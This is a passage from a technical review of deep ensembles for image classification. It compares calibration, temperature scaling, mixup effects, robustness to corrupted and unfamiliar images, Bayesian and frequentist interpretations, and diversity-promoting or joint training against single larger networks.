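Fitting one temperature after averaging (pool-then-calibrate) gave the ensemble its best ECE and NLL, but the scaled single networks had a lower ECE than any of the ensembles, 2.1% against 3.4%. The ensemble was more accurate than the scaled single networks and its NLL was 0.30 nats lower, but someone who needs only a low ECE on ordinary images does not need an ensemble.

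Wu and Gales tested four designs on CIFAR-100, with ten networks of each. They trained on 45,000 images and used another 5,000 to choose temperatures. The table gives the ECE of each ensemble. The last column uses six temperatures instead of one, each for a different range of the ensemble's confidence.

| Design | Accuracy | Unscaled | Scaled before averaging | Scaled after averaging | Six temperatures after averaging |
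|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49.2% | 11.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| DenseNet-100 | 81.3% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 83.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

Temperature scaling after averaging was at least as good as scaling before it for every design, but the difference exceeded the reported uncertainty only for LeNet, a small network from the 1990s. The DenseNet-121 ensemble needed no correction. Using six temperatures noticeably helped two of the designs.

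Wu and Gales chose the temperatures that gave the lowest ECE on the held-out images. For DenseNet-100, scaling after averaging lowered the ECE but raised the NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. Choosing the temperature by NLL instead would make such an increase less likely.

Scaling before averaging more than doubled the ECE in Rahaman and Thiery's experiment but did no harm in this table, probably because the table's temperatures suit the ensemble's output. When Wu and Gales set the temperatures to calibrate the members themselves, the ensemble was underconfident with every design they plotted, as it was in Rahaman and Thiery's experiment.

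Rahaman and Thiery also tried applying one shared temperature to every member before averaging, choosing the value that gave the ensemble the lowest NLL. This left the members slightly overconfident and the ensemble nearly calibrated, and it performed about as well as pool-then-calibrate, which is simpler. The order of averaging and temperature scaling therefore seems to matter less than whether the temperature is chosen to calibrate the ensemble or its individual members.

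### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

The same reasoning applies to other training settings. Practitioners usually choose these settings for one network and reuse them for every member. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, measured how much this hurts the ensemble. Their image experiments used ensembles of four small WideResNets, with 2.7 million parameters each, on CIFAR-10.

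Each temperature scaling experiment was repeated with ten random seeds, and 5% of the training images were held out to choose the temperatures by negative log-likelihood.

| | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled ensemble | 0.009 | 0.134 |
| Each member scaled separately | 0.013 | 0.136 |
| One shared temperature, chosen for the ensemble | 0.005 | 0.133 |

The ranking agrees with the earlier work, but the differences are much smaller than on CIFAR-100. The unscaled ensemble was already within one percentage point of perfect calibration by this measure. The ensemble of four networks was also only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than a single network, so scaling the members separately could not do much harm. In a further test with a single seed, Fredsgaard and Schmidt found nearly identical NLL and ECE whether they applied the temperature before or after averaging.

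The number of held-out images mattered more than the order. With only 50 or 100, a shared temperature sometimes failed badly, and the ensemble's average NLL over the ten seeds rose to 0.544 and 1.052. This is probably because an ensemble with a 4% error rate makes only about two mistakes on 50 images. About one such sample in eight would contain no mistakes, and fitting the temperature to it would push the confidence towards 100%. Holding out 20% of the images avoids this but leaves fewer for training. The unscaled ensemble's error rose from about 4.1% with very small held-out sets to 4.65%, and its NLL rose from 0.129 to 0.145. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that holding out 1% to 5% usually worked best.

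They also tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. The best value was 0.00075 for one network and 0.00056 for the ensemble. Using the lower value reduced the ensemble's ECE from 0.009 to 0.006 and its NLL from 0.129 to 0.127, without a significant change in error. The individual members became slightly less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.013 instead of 0.012.

Without any weight decay, the single networks had an ECE of 0.058 and the ensemble 0.018, so averaging removed much of the overconfidence. However, the ensemble's NLL was 0.247, almost twice that of the tuned ensemble, so good calibration did not make up for badly regularised members.

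Early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out images stops improving, gave the most consistent benefit. Monitoring the ensemble's loss instead of each member's made the networks train longer and improved the ensemble's error, NLL and ECE on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling then did not improve the results significantly further. However, the advice to calibrate jointly does not hold for every task. On a small set of molecular graphs, a shared temperature raised the ensemble's ECE from 0.028 to 0.039 with 5% of the data held out.

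### Strong data augmentation

Most of the networks described so far were overconfident before averaging. Some forms of data augmentation, the practice of altering training images to create more variety, make networks underconfident instead. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Networks trained on such labels tend to be underconfident on ordinary images, and averaging their predictions makes the underconfidence worse.

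Rahaman and Thiery showed the effect with only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. All the networks in this table were also trained with standard augmentation, such as flips and rotations.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no mixup | 63.7% | 20.7% | 1.509 |
| One network, mixup | 66.5% | 7.0% | 1.03 |
| Thirty networks, mixup | 70.7% | 13.9% | 0.961 |
| Thirty networks, mixup, one temperature after averaging | 69.9% | 3.3% | 0.910 |

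Mixup greatly improved the calibration of the single network, which was very overconfident without it. Averaging thirty mixup-trained networks doubled the ECE, although accuracy and NLL both improved. Most of the increase came from the first few networks. In a related test, the ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen.

Fitting a single temperature after averaging corrected the problem and required only 50 held-out images. The fit was more stable here than in Fredsgaard and Schmidt's experiments because these ensembles misclassified about 30% of images, or about 15 of the 50. Accuracy in the last row is slightly lower because training used 950 images instead of 1,000. Fitting the temperature on the training images did not work.

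The problem also affects methods that average several versions of one network. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on the full CIFAR datasets and averaged twenty predictions from either Monte Carlo dropout or SWAG, which samples weights from a distribution fitted around the end of a training run. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised the ECE from 4.9% to 9.1% for dropout and from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ECE by about one percentage point for each method.

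*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) confirmed that mixup worsens the calibration of deep ensembles. It found the same for BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights. The paper proposed CAMixup, a version of mixup designed to correct the underconfidence. CAMixup worked well for BatchEnsemble, with an ECE of 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on CIFAR-100, but less well for deep ensembles, with 1.9% and 5.2%. Deep ensembles were best calibrated with AugMix, which combines several altered copies of the same image and so never blends labels.

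Augmentation can also make the members differ more. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trained each member with a different kind of augmentation and mixed in some unaltered images, which prevented miscalibration on ordinary test images. Accuracy and calibration improved on both ordinary and shifted images.

These results limit how far the early findings apply to current practice. Heavy augmentation is now common, so an ensemble trained with a modern recipe may well be underconfident before scaling. It is safer to check the ensemble's calibration on held-out images than to assume that averaging has improved it.

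### Blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images

A temperature fitted on ordinary images may be wrong for lower-quality images. Ovadia and colleagues tested this using 20-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones for ImageNet. They altered the test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, at five strengths each. This gave 80 altered versions of each test set, with the correct labels unchanged.

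The deep ensembles had ten members and no temperature scaling. The alternatives included a single network, the same network with a temperature fitted on undamaged images, and Monte Carlo dropout with 128 predictions per image. The table gives medians over the 80 damaged test sets. For ECE, it also gives the upper quartile, which a quarter of those sets exceeded.

| | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE | Median NLL |
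|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| One network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 2.912 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 2.837 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 3.046 |
| Ten-network ensemble | 0.032 | 0.053 | 2.446 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 1.120 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.871 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.771 |
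| Ten-network ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.653 |

The table leaves out the quartiles of the NLL because the published ones for CIFAR-10 appear to have their labels reversed.

On damaged ImageNet images, the ensemble's median ECE was less than a third of the single network's and less than half of the scaled network's. Its median NLL was 0.466 nats (16%) lower than the single network's. That reduction is about three times what ten networks achieve on undamaged images in nats, but about the same in percentage terms.

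The upper quartiles show that the ensemble's lead in calibration was largest where the damage did the most harm. On CIFAR-10, the scaled single network had an ECE above 0.18 on a quarter of the damaged test sets, while the ensemble had an ECE above 0.11 on a quarter of them. Every method, including the ensemble, became less accurate and less well calibrated as the damage increased.

Temperature scaling still helped the single network on damaged images. It improved median NLL by just over half as much as the ensemble did on CIFAR-10, but by only 16% as much on ImageNet. Gillis and Trappenberg's caution that ensembles have a smaller advantage once single networks are well calibrated therefore applies much more to damaged CIFAR-10 images than to damaged ImageNet images.

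Rahaman and Thiery's formula may explain why an ensemble adapts to damaged images better than a fixed temperature does. A fixed temperature applies the same rule to every image, damaged or not. Averaging reduces confidence most where the members disagree, so if damage makes them disagree more, the ensemble becomes less confident on the damaged images.

Ensembles did not come first on every measure:

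- **Median ECE on CIFAR-10.** Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.034, slightly better than the ensemble's 0.037.
- **Test sets with little miscalibration.** The lower quartile of the ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.021 for dropout, 0.022 for temperature scaling and 0.031 for the ensemble. On ImageNet it was 0.017 for dropout and 0.022 for the ensemble.
- **Handwritten digits.** When Ovadia and colleagues rotated or shifted the digits, variational inference had the best Brier score by a wide margin. It was hard to apply to larger problems, and they had no ImageNet results for it.

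Dropout had a low ECE on damaged ImageNet images, but its median NLL, which reflects the overall quality of the probabilities, was 3.046, worse than that of an ordinary single network. The ensemble had the best median NLL and Brier score on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Ovadia and colleagues also measured how often confident predictions were right, which matters to users who act only on those predictions. On moderately blurred images, confident predictions from the ensemble and dropout were right more often than those from the other methods. Increasing the ensemble to fifty networks on CIFAR-10 helped a little more, but five networks provided most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve results on images with medium or high levels of damage.

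Mixup can make an unscaled ensemble worse calibrated than a single network on damaged images too. Rahaman and Thiery tested networks trained with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using test images with added Gaussian noise. Averaging the networks' predictions raised the ECE from 6.6% to 15.1%, although the NLL improved from 1.237 to 1.145. Scaling the averaged predictions with a single temperature reduced the ECE to 1.7% and the NLL to 1.059. This result is more encouraging for temperature scaling than those of Ovadia and colleagues, but it covers only one kind of damage and a very small training set.

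Undamaged images can also be unfamiliar. In the same low-data setting, Rahaman and Thiery measured how far each ordinary CIFAR-10 test image was from the nearest training image, using image features learned without labels. The ensembles' predictions grew more uncertain with distance, but not enough to match the fall in accuracy, so the ensembles were overconfident on the least familiar images, whatever the amount of mixup.

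### Images of unknown classes

A classifier divides its probability among the classes it was trained on, even if an image shows something else. Such an image has no correct label among those classes, so accuracy and NLL do not apply. Researchers instead check whether the classifier's predictions are more uncertain on these images than on ordinary test images. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal probability.

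Ovadia and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Temperature scaling produced the highest entropy on these images. The ensemble's entropy was also high, and the ensemble was more accurate on CIFAR-10. With the simpler networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods gave confident answers to images that contained no digits.

High entropy on unknown classes is useful only if ordinary images have lower entropy. Rahaman and Thiery therefore measured the difference in median entropy between the two groups, using as unknowns the CIFAR-100 classes that do not resemble anything in CIFAR-10. The difference was 0.342 for single networks, 0.359 for an ensemble and 0.521 for an ensemble with a temperature fitted after averaging. The larger difference after fitting the temperature does not necessarily mean that the two groups overlap less, because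 changing the temperature stretches or shrinks the whole entropy scale.

A measure called AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the images rank by uncertainty score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image of an unknown class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) used AUROC to compare a five-network ensemble with several alternatives, all based on 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10.

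| | House numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs | Random noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 | 0.873 |
| Five-network ensemble | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Ray's detector | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

The nearest-neighbour method needs only one trained network. It compares an image's features, the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits, with those of the training images, and treats a large distance as a sign of an unknown class. Its average is higher than the ensemble's only because it recognises random noise so well; the ensemble did better on both sets of photographs. On noise, the ensemble did worse than even a single network, possibly because its uncertainty score was the variance between members, which is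 low if they all make the same mistake.

Ray's own detector was best in every column. It also measures distances between features, and it feeds these and the entropy to a small extra network that learns to separate known from unknown images. Its training included 5,000 house-number images and some random noise, so two of the three tests were not entirely new to it. A version trained with noise but no house numbers still averaged 0.938. The detector's lead over the ensemble was smallest on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which are the fairest test because neither version trained on them.

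The comparison with a single network is less reliable. Ray's single network classified only 87% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 95% for the ensemble. Averaging five networks usually improves CIFAR-10 accuracy by about one percentage point, so the ensemble's members were probably much better trained than the single network. That would exaggerate the ensemble's lead over the single network and put the nearest-neighbour method, which used the single network's features, at a disadvantage.

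## Why does averaging independently trained networks help?

An ensemble's negative log-likelihood (NLL) and Brier score are never worse than the averages of its members' scores, and the gain grows as the members' predictions differ more. Random initial weights are enough to produce these differences, because training from each start ends at a different solution. Both Bayesian and frequentist interpretations of these differences exist, but neither fully fits the evidence. Training large networks to differ more has usually made their ensembles worse.

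### What averaging guarantees

Take one image, and let p_1 to p_M be the probabilities that the M members give to its correct class. The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean:

(p_1 + … + p_M) / M ≥ (p_1 × … × p_M)^(1/M)

The left side is the ensemble's probability, p̄. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−ln p̄ ≤ (1/M) × Σ_m (−ln p_m)

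The ensemble's NLL is at most its members' mean NLL, because the negative logarithm is convex and a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values (Jensen's inequality). This holds for every image and so for every test set. The two NLLs are equal only if all the members give the correct class the same probability, however they divide the rest among the wrong classes.

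For the Brier score, the gain has an exact formula. Let p_m now stand for member m's whole list of class probabilities, p̄ for the average list, and t for the correct answer, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Each member's error has two parts:

p_m − t = (p_m − p̄) + (p̄ − t)

Square both sides, add up over the classes and average over the members. The cross term disappears because the deviations p_m − p̄ sum to zero, which leaves

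mean of the members' Brier scores = ensemble's Brier score + (1/M) × Σ_m Σ_k (p_mk − p̄_k)²

The last term is the variance of the members' predictions. For the two networks that gave the correct class 0.9 and 0.3, the variance is 0.18, which is the gap between their mean score of 0.50 and the ensemble's 0.32. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use this identity to interpret the variance as the improvement to expect from ensembling. The variance doesn't depend on the correct label, so anyone can calculate that improvement from unlabelled images.

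The identity also shows how the gain depends on ensemble size. If the M members are independent draws with total variance σ², the expected gain is σ² × (1 − 1/M), so five networks provide 80% of the largest possible gain and ten provide 90%. In the 2017 Inception results, five networks lowered the Brier score from 0.317 to 0.280. By this formula, ten networks should reach 0.275, which matches the measured value.

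Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, extend the idea to other losses. They define diversity as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, which gives

ensemble's loss = members' average loss − diversity

For any loss with a second derivative, this diversity is provably a weighted variance of the members' predictions around their average. The weights depend on how sharply the loss curves. If the loss is convex, diversity cannot be negative.

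An ensemble may not beat its best member, as the two-network example showed. This seldom matters for deep ensembles, because networks of the same design usually have almost the same overall score, so an ensemble that clearly beats their average also beats the best of them.

Accuracy has no such guarantee, because the number of mistakes is not a convex function of the probabilities. Suppose three networks sort images into two classes. On every image, two of them give the correct class a probability of 0.55 and the third gives it 0.1, with each network being the third equally often. Each network is right on two-thirds of the images. The ensemble always gives the correct class 0.4, so it is always wrong, even though its NLL of 0.916 is better than the members' mean of 1.166. Real ensembles usually gain accuracy, but this is known only from experiments. The expected calibration error has no guarantee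 either, and averaging doubled it in Rahaman and Thiery's mixup experiment.

### Why random starts are enough

Members with the same design, training images and settings still differ because a network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. Many sets of weights fit the training images about equally well, and the set that training reaches depends on the starting weights.

Two networks can have different weights and still make the same predictions. For example, renumbering the units in a layer rearranges the weights but leaves every output the same. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared networks by their predictions as well as their weights. Their main measure was disagreement, the share of test images for which two networks choose different classes. They tested two small convolutional networks and a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with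 accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90% respectively, and ran larger tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Copies of a network saved at different points in one training run had similar weights and mostly predicted the same classes. Networks trained from different initial weights disagreed much more in their predictions, and their final weights were almost uncorrelated.

Fort and colleagues then tried four ways of obtaining many networks from a single trained one, as common approximate Bayesian methods do:

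- moving the weights in a random direction
- applying dropout
- drawing each weight from a bell curve fitted to its recent values during training
- drawing the weights from a similar distribution that also captures the main correlations between them

Any method can create disagreement by damaging the weights, so the comparison must account for accuracy. Fort and colleagues divided each network's disagreement with the original by its error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. New random starts gave a better combination of accuracy and disagreement than any of the four methods, and the advantage of new starts was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

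The differences were also large on unfamiliar images. The next table shows how much the predictions of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 varied around their average on images of house numbers. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if all five networks give the same probabilities.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Five random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
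| One training run | 0.153 |
| Fitted distribution with correlations | 0.087 |
| Fitted distribution without correlations | 0.034 |

Starting from different random weights does not make the networks' mistakes independent. Two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of images if they made their mistakes independently and at random. Fort and colleagues found that real pairs disagree less than this kind of calculation predicts, probably because some images are hard for every network.

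Both the initial weights and the order of the training images contribute to the differences between networks. The initial weights matter more, although the order has a larger effect at high learning rates. On graphics processors, even two runs with the same initial weights and the same order did not give exactly the same predictions.

According to the usual explanation, as Gillis and Trappenberg summarise it, ensemble members settle in separate low-loss regions with high-loss barriers between them. Loss does rise along a straight line between two solutions, but Fort and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that a curved path of low loss can connect them. Accuracy stays nearly constant along this path while the predictions change. An ensemble therefore needs solutions that classify images differently, whether or not those solutions lie in isolated regions.

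### The Bayesian interpretation

In symbols, a Bayesian neural network's average over its posterior is an integral over weight settings w, given the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that an ensemble itself approximates the Bayesian average of predictions over the posterior, often better than the standard methods do. They reason that the goal is an accurate average prediction, which does not require an accurate picture of the whole posterior. A second weight setting that makes the same predictions as the first adds almost nothing to the average. Variational inference usually draws all its samples near one solution, where predictions vary little, while each member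 of a deep ensemble comes from a different solution.

They illustrated this with a small regression problem whose Bayesian answer they could calculate almost exactly. A deep ensemble came closer to that answer as it grew towards fifty networks. Variational inference hardly improved with more samples, and its predictions were far too confident in the gaps between groups of data points.

Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles resemble a Bayesian average, which assumes that one weight setting is correct and concentrates on it as data accumulate. The members of a deep ensemble are repeated attempts to fit the same model, so they too should converge as the data increase. This is their reply to the objection that some ensemble methods work differently, by combining models into a richer one that no single member could match.

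Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, set out the assumptions for regression. Weight decay of strength λ is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior for each weight, with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Each trained network then sits at a local peak of the posterior, w_m. The approximation replaces the posterior with M equal spikes at those peaks:

p(w | D) ≈ (1/M) × Σ_m δ(w − w_m)

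Here δ is a distribution with all its probability at one point. Putting this into the integral gives the average of the members' predictions, which is the deep ensemble's prediction.

The approximation is crude because it counts every peak equally, however much of the posterior lies around it, and gives the peaks no width. Hoffmann and Elster point out that ignoring the width can seriously understate uncertainty about the model, and they propose widening each peak into a bell curve after training. Wilson and Izmailov did something similar for image networks with MultiSWAG, which samples 20 weight settings around each separately trained solution. With the same number of training runs, MultiSWAG clearly outperformed deep ensembles on heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, as one would expect if the missing width matters.

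A direct test requires the Bayesian answer for a real image network. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) estimated it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior and records that position at intervals. If the method runs for long enough, the recorded positions are samples from the true posterior. The researchers ran it three times on a 20-layer residual network, using 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images without augmentation. The runs kept 720 samples in total and took more computation than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

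The table compares the result with those of a deep ensemble of fifty networks and several other methods. "Same class" is the share of test images for which a method predicts the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. "Distance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images. The first row compares one Hamiltonian run with the other two, which shows how much the reference varies between runs.

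| | Accuracy | Same class | Distance | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Fifty-network ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Langevin sampling with momentum and cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

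On undamaged images, the deep ensemble is clearly closer to the Bayesian answer than variational inference and about as close as basic Langevin sampling, which adds noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights keep moving through the posterior. This result supports Wilson and Izmailov's argument. But the ensemble chooses a different class from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 8.5% of the images, whereas a separate Hamiltonian run does so on 6.0%.

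The results on damaged images are harder to reconcile with the Bayesian explanation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is no more accurate on them than a single ordinary network, while the ensemble is about six percentage points better. The ensemble's advantage on these images therefore can't come from its closeness to the exact Bayesian average, at least with this network and prior. Similarly, the Langevin method that is closer to the exact Bayesian average is less accurate on damaged images than the other one. Izmailov and colleagues found that sharpening the posterior made Hamiltonian Monte Carlo much more robust, but the result is no longer the standard Bayesian average.

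Nobody can prove that the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs covered the whole posterior. Different runs gave similar predictions. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a common convergence check, although some individual weights clearly failed it. Even a single run found solutions that made different predictions, which fits the evidence that low-loss paths connect different solutions.

Abe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because they consider the members' disagreement on shifted images inconsistent with treating members as true posterior samples. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, later work by Wild and colleagues (2023) links deep ensembles to variational inference more rigorously. They also describe a modified method by Pearce and colleagues (2020) that makes the ensemble approximate the posterior by pulling each member's weights towards its own random draw from the prior.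 In their view, the ordinary deep ensemble still lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods.

### The frequentist interpretation

A frequentist asks how much a prediction would change if someone collected a new training set, ran the training again with new random numbers, or did both. A deep ensemble repeats only the training. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured how much of the total variation this leaves out.

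Their measure of variation for an image is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is zero if the networks all agree, even if they agree that the image is ambiguous. To imitate new training sets, they gave the existing training images random weights, a form of the bootstrap that keeps every image in use. They trained several networks on each reweighted set, which let them divide the variation exactly:

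total variation = variation between training sets + average variation between networks trained on the same set

The CIFAR-10 test used ten 18-layer residual networks trained on each of ten reweighted sets, plus an ordinary deep ensemble of ten. The ImageNet test used four networks on each of four reweighted sets, plus an ensemble of four. A third test used 900 photographs of skin lesions and small networks that took their input from an existing image network. The second and third columns give typical sizes relative to the variation between networks trained on the same set, and the last column gives the rank correlation with that variation across images.

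| | Variation between training sets | Deep ensemble's variation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Randomness in training is therefore the larger source of variation in all three cases, accounting for about 83% of the total on CIFAR-10 and 67% on ImageNet. A deep ensemble captures most of this variation and ranks images by it in nearly the right order. But it misses the variation between training sets, so its spread is only about 78% of the total on CIFAR-10 and 61% on ImageNet.

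This may also explain why training on ordinary bootstrap samples did not improve the original deep ensembles. Bootstrapping adds only the smaller source of variation and leaves each network fewer distinct images to learn from.

Jain and Bates prove that, as the training set grows, their measure of total bootstrap variation approaches the Bayesian uncertainty calculated from the posterior. They assume that some weight setting reproduces the true probabilities exactly and that the data can identify it. They acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks, and the second fails whenever renumbering the units leaves the outputs unchanged. The measured split between the two sources of variation does not depend on the theorem.

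### Training the members to differ

The ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus their diversity. Rewarding diversity during training also changes the average loss, so it can improve the ensemble only if diversity increases by more than the average loss does. In random forests, the methods used to make the decision trees more varied also make them individually weaker, but the added diversity outweighs the increase in average loss.

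Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether encouraging diversity among members also improves ensembles of neural networks. They trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, with three members per ensemble on ImageNet and four on the other datasets. During training, they either rewarded or penalised diversity, using four measures of it.

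Rewarding diversity improved 73% of the small-network ensembles, but it made 61% of the large-network ensembles worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Penalising diversity harmed more than half of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ensembles performed as well as before or better. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three 18-layer residual networks had an accuracy of 71.49% with ordinary training, 71.37% with a slight penalty for diversity, 71.10% with a moderate reward and 70.16% with a strong reward.

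Rewarding diversity can hurt an ensemble of large networks because these networks classify most images correctly and with high confidence. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.98. They can differ noticeably only if at least one of them lowers its probability, and the others can rise by at most 0.02, which is too little to compensate. If one member drops to 0.60, the ensemble's probability falls to 0.885 and its NLL rises from 0.020 to 0.122. A reward that increased diversity only on misclassified images would avoid this, but which test images will be misclassified isn't known during training. Abe and colleagues found that the images with the largest increases in diversity were mostly ones that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly.

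Two further results support this explanation. The reward did improve ensembles of large networks in regression, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. It also harmed classifiers less when they were trained with label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions.

Joint training is a more direct approach. It trains all the members together to minimise the ensemble's loss, which is what matters in use, rather than each member's own loss. Jeffares and colleagues compared joint and independent training on ImageNet with eight network designs, and independent training did better with all eight. Four of the results are below.

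| Design | Members | Accuracy, independent training | Accuracy, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |

Jeffares and colleagues attribute the failure of joint training to what they call learner collusion. Suppose two networks both predict the correct value, 5. If one shifts its prediction to 3 and the other to 7, their average is still 5, but their measured diversity rises from zero. The ensemble's loss stays the same, so joint training does nothing to prevent such shifts. The shifts add no useful variety and may not cancel on new data.

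As expected, joint training on four regression datasets often produced diversity much larger than the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting a constant offset from each member's predictions removed about half of this diversity without changing the ensemble's output. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, jointly trained ensembles also had a larger gap between training and test losses.

Both papers' training objectives include the members' average loss minus β times the diversity, where β = 0 is independent training and β = 1 is joint training. The strong diversity reward in Abe and colleagues' ImageNet test corresponds to β = 0.9 and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Full joint training of ResNet-18s lowered accuracy by 5.4 points in the other experiment. The ensembles differed in size and training settings, but the pattern agrees with Jeffares and colleagues' observation that collusion usually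 appears as β approaches 1. They think partly joint training deserves further study. When β is above 1, the objective has no minimum, because the training loss can fall without limit as diversity grows.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt tuned shared settings for the ensemble as a whole, but each member still trained on its own loss.

Diversity can also come from combining different network designs, which doesn't have to make any member worse. Abe and colleagues formed more than a thousand such ensembles from 31 designs for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. Mixed ensembles did slightly better than single-design ensembles with equally good members. Using better members helped far more than mixing designs, even though the best networks made nearly identical predictions.

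Independent training also has practical advantages over joint training. Users don't have to choose how strongly to reward diversity, and they can add or remove members without retraining the rest. In the regression tests, removing a few members at random had little effect on independently trained ensembles but sharply increased the error of jointly trained ones.

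## Would one larger network do as well?

A single larger network can usually match a deep ensemble on both ordinary and shifted images, but it may need more computation. Two or three medium-sized networks often match the accuracy of one large image classifier with fewer arithmetic operations and less training. For small classifiers, enlarging the network is the better use of computation. Most comparisons of computation measured accuracy, so it is less clear which option gives better probabilities for the same amount of computation.

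### A larger network with the same scores

Abe and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, which are 18-layer residual networks, with one WideResNet-18-4, which has the same depth but wider layers. They tested both models on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected and labelled in the same way. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 make more mistakes on the newer set.

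| | Four ResNet-18s | One WideResNet-18-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 94.26% | 94.28% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 | 86.10% | 86.26% |
| Brier score on CIFAR-10 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Brier score on CIFAR-10.1 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Two classifiers can have the same average score and still do well on different images. Abe and colleagues therefore measured, image by image, how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on the Brier score of one baseline ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

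Part of that correlation arises because both improvements are measured against the same baseline, and almost any other classifier can do better on an image that the baseline gets badly wrong. To allow for this, Abe and colleagues repeated the comparison between two single networks with similar scores and between two ensembles with similar scores. They found no statistically significant difference between these results and the original one. The improvements from the ensemble and the larger network are therefore about as correlated as those from two ensembles.

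The result was similar for an ensemble of VGG-11 networks and the same WideResNet, tested on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but takes its images from ImageNet. The accuracies of this pair were further apart, at 93.4% and 94.3% on CIFAR-10.

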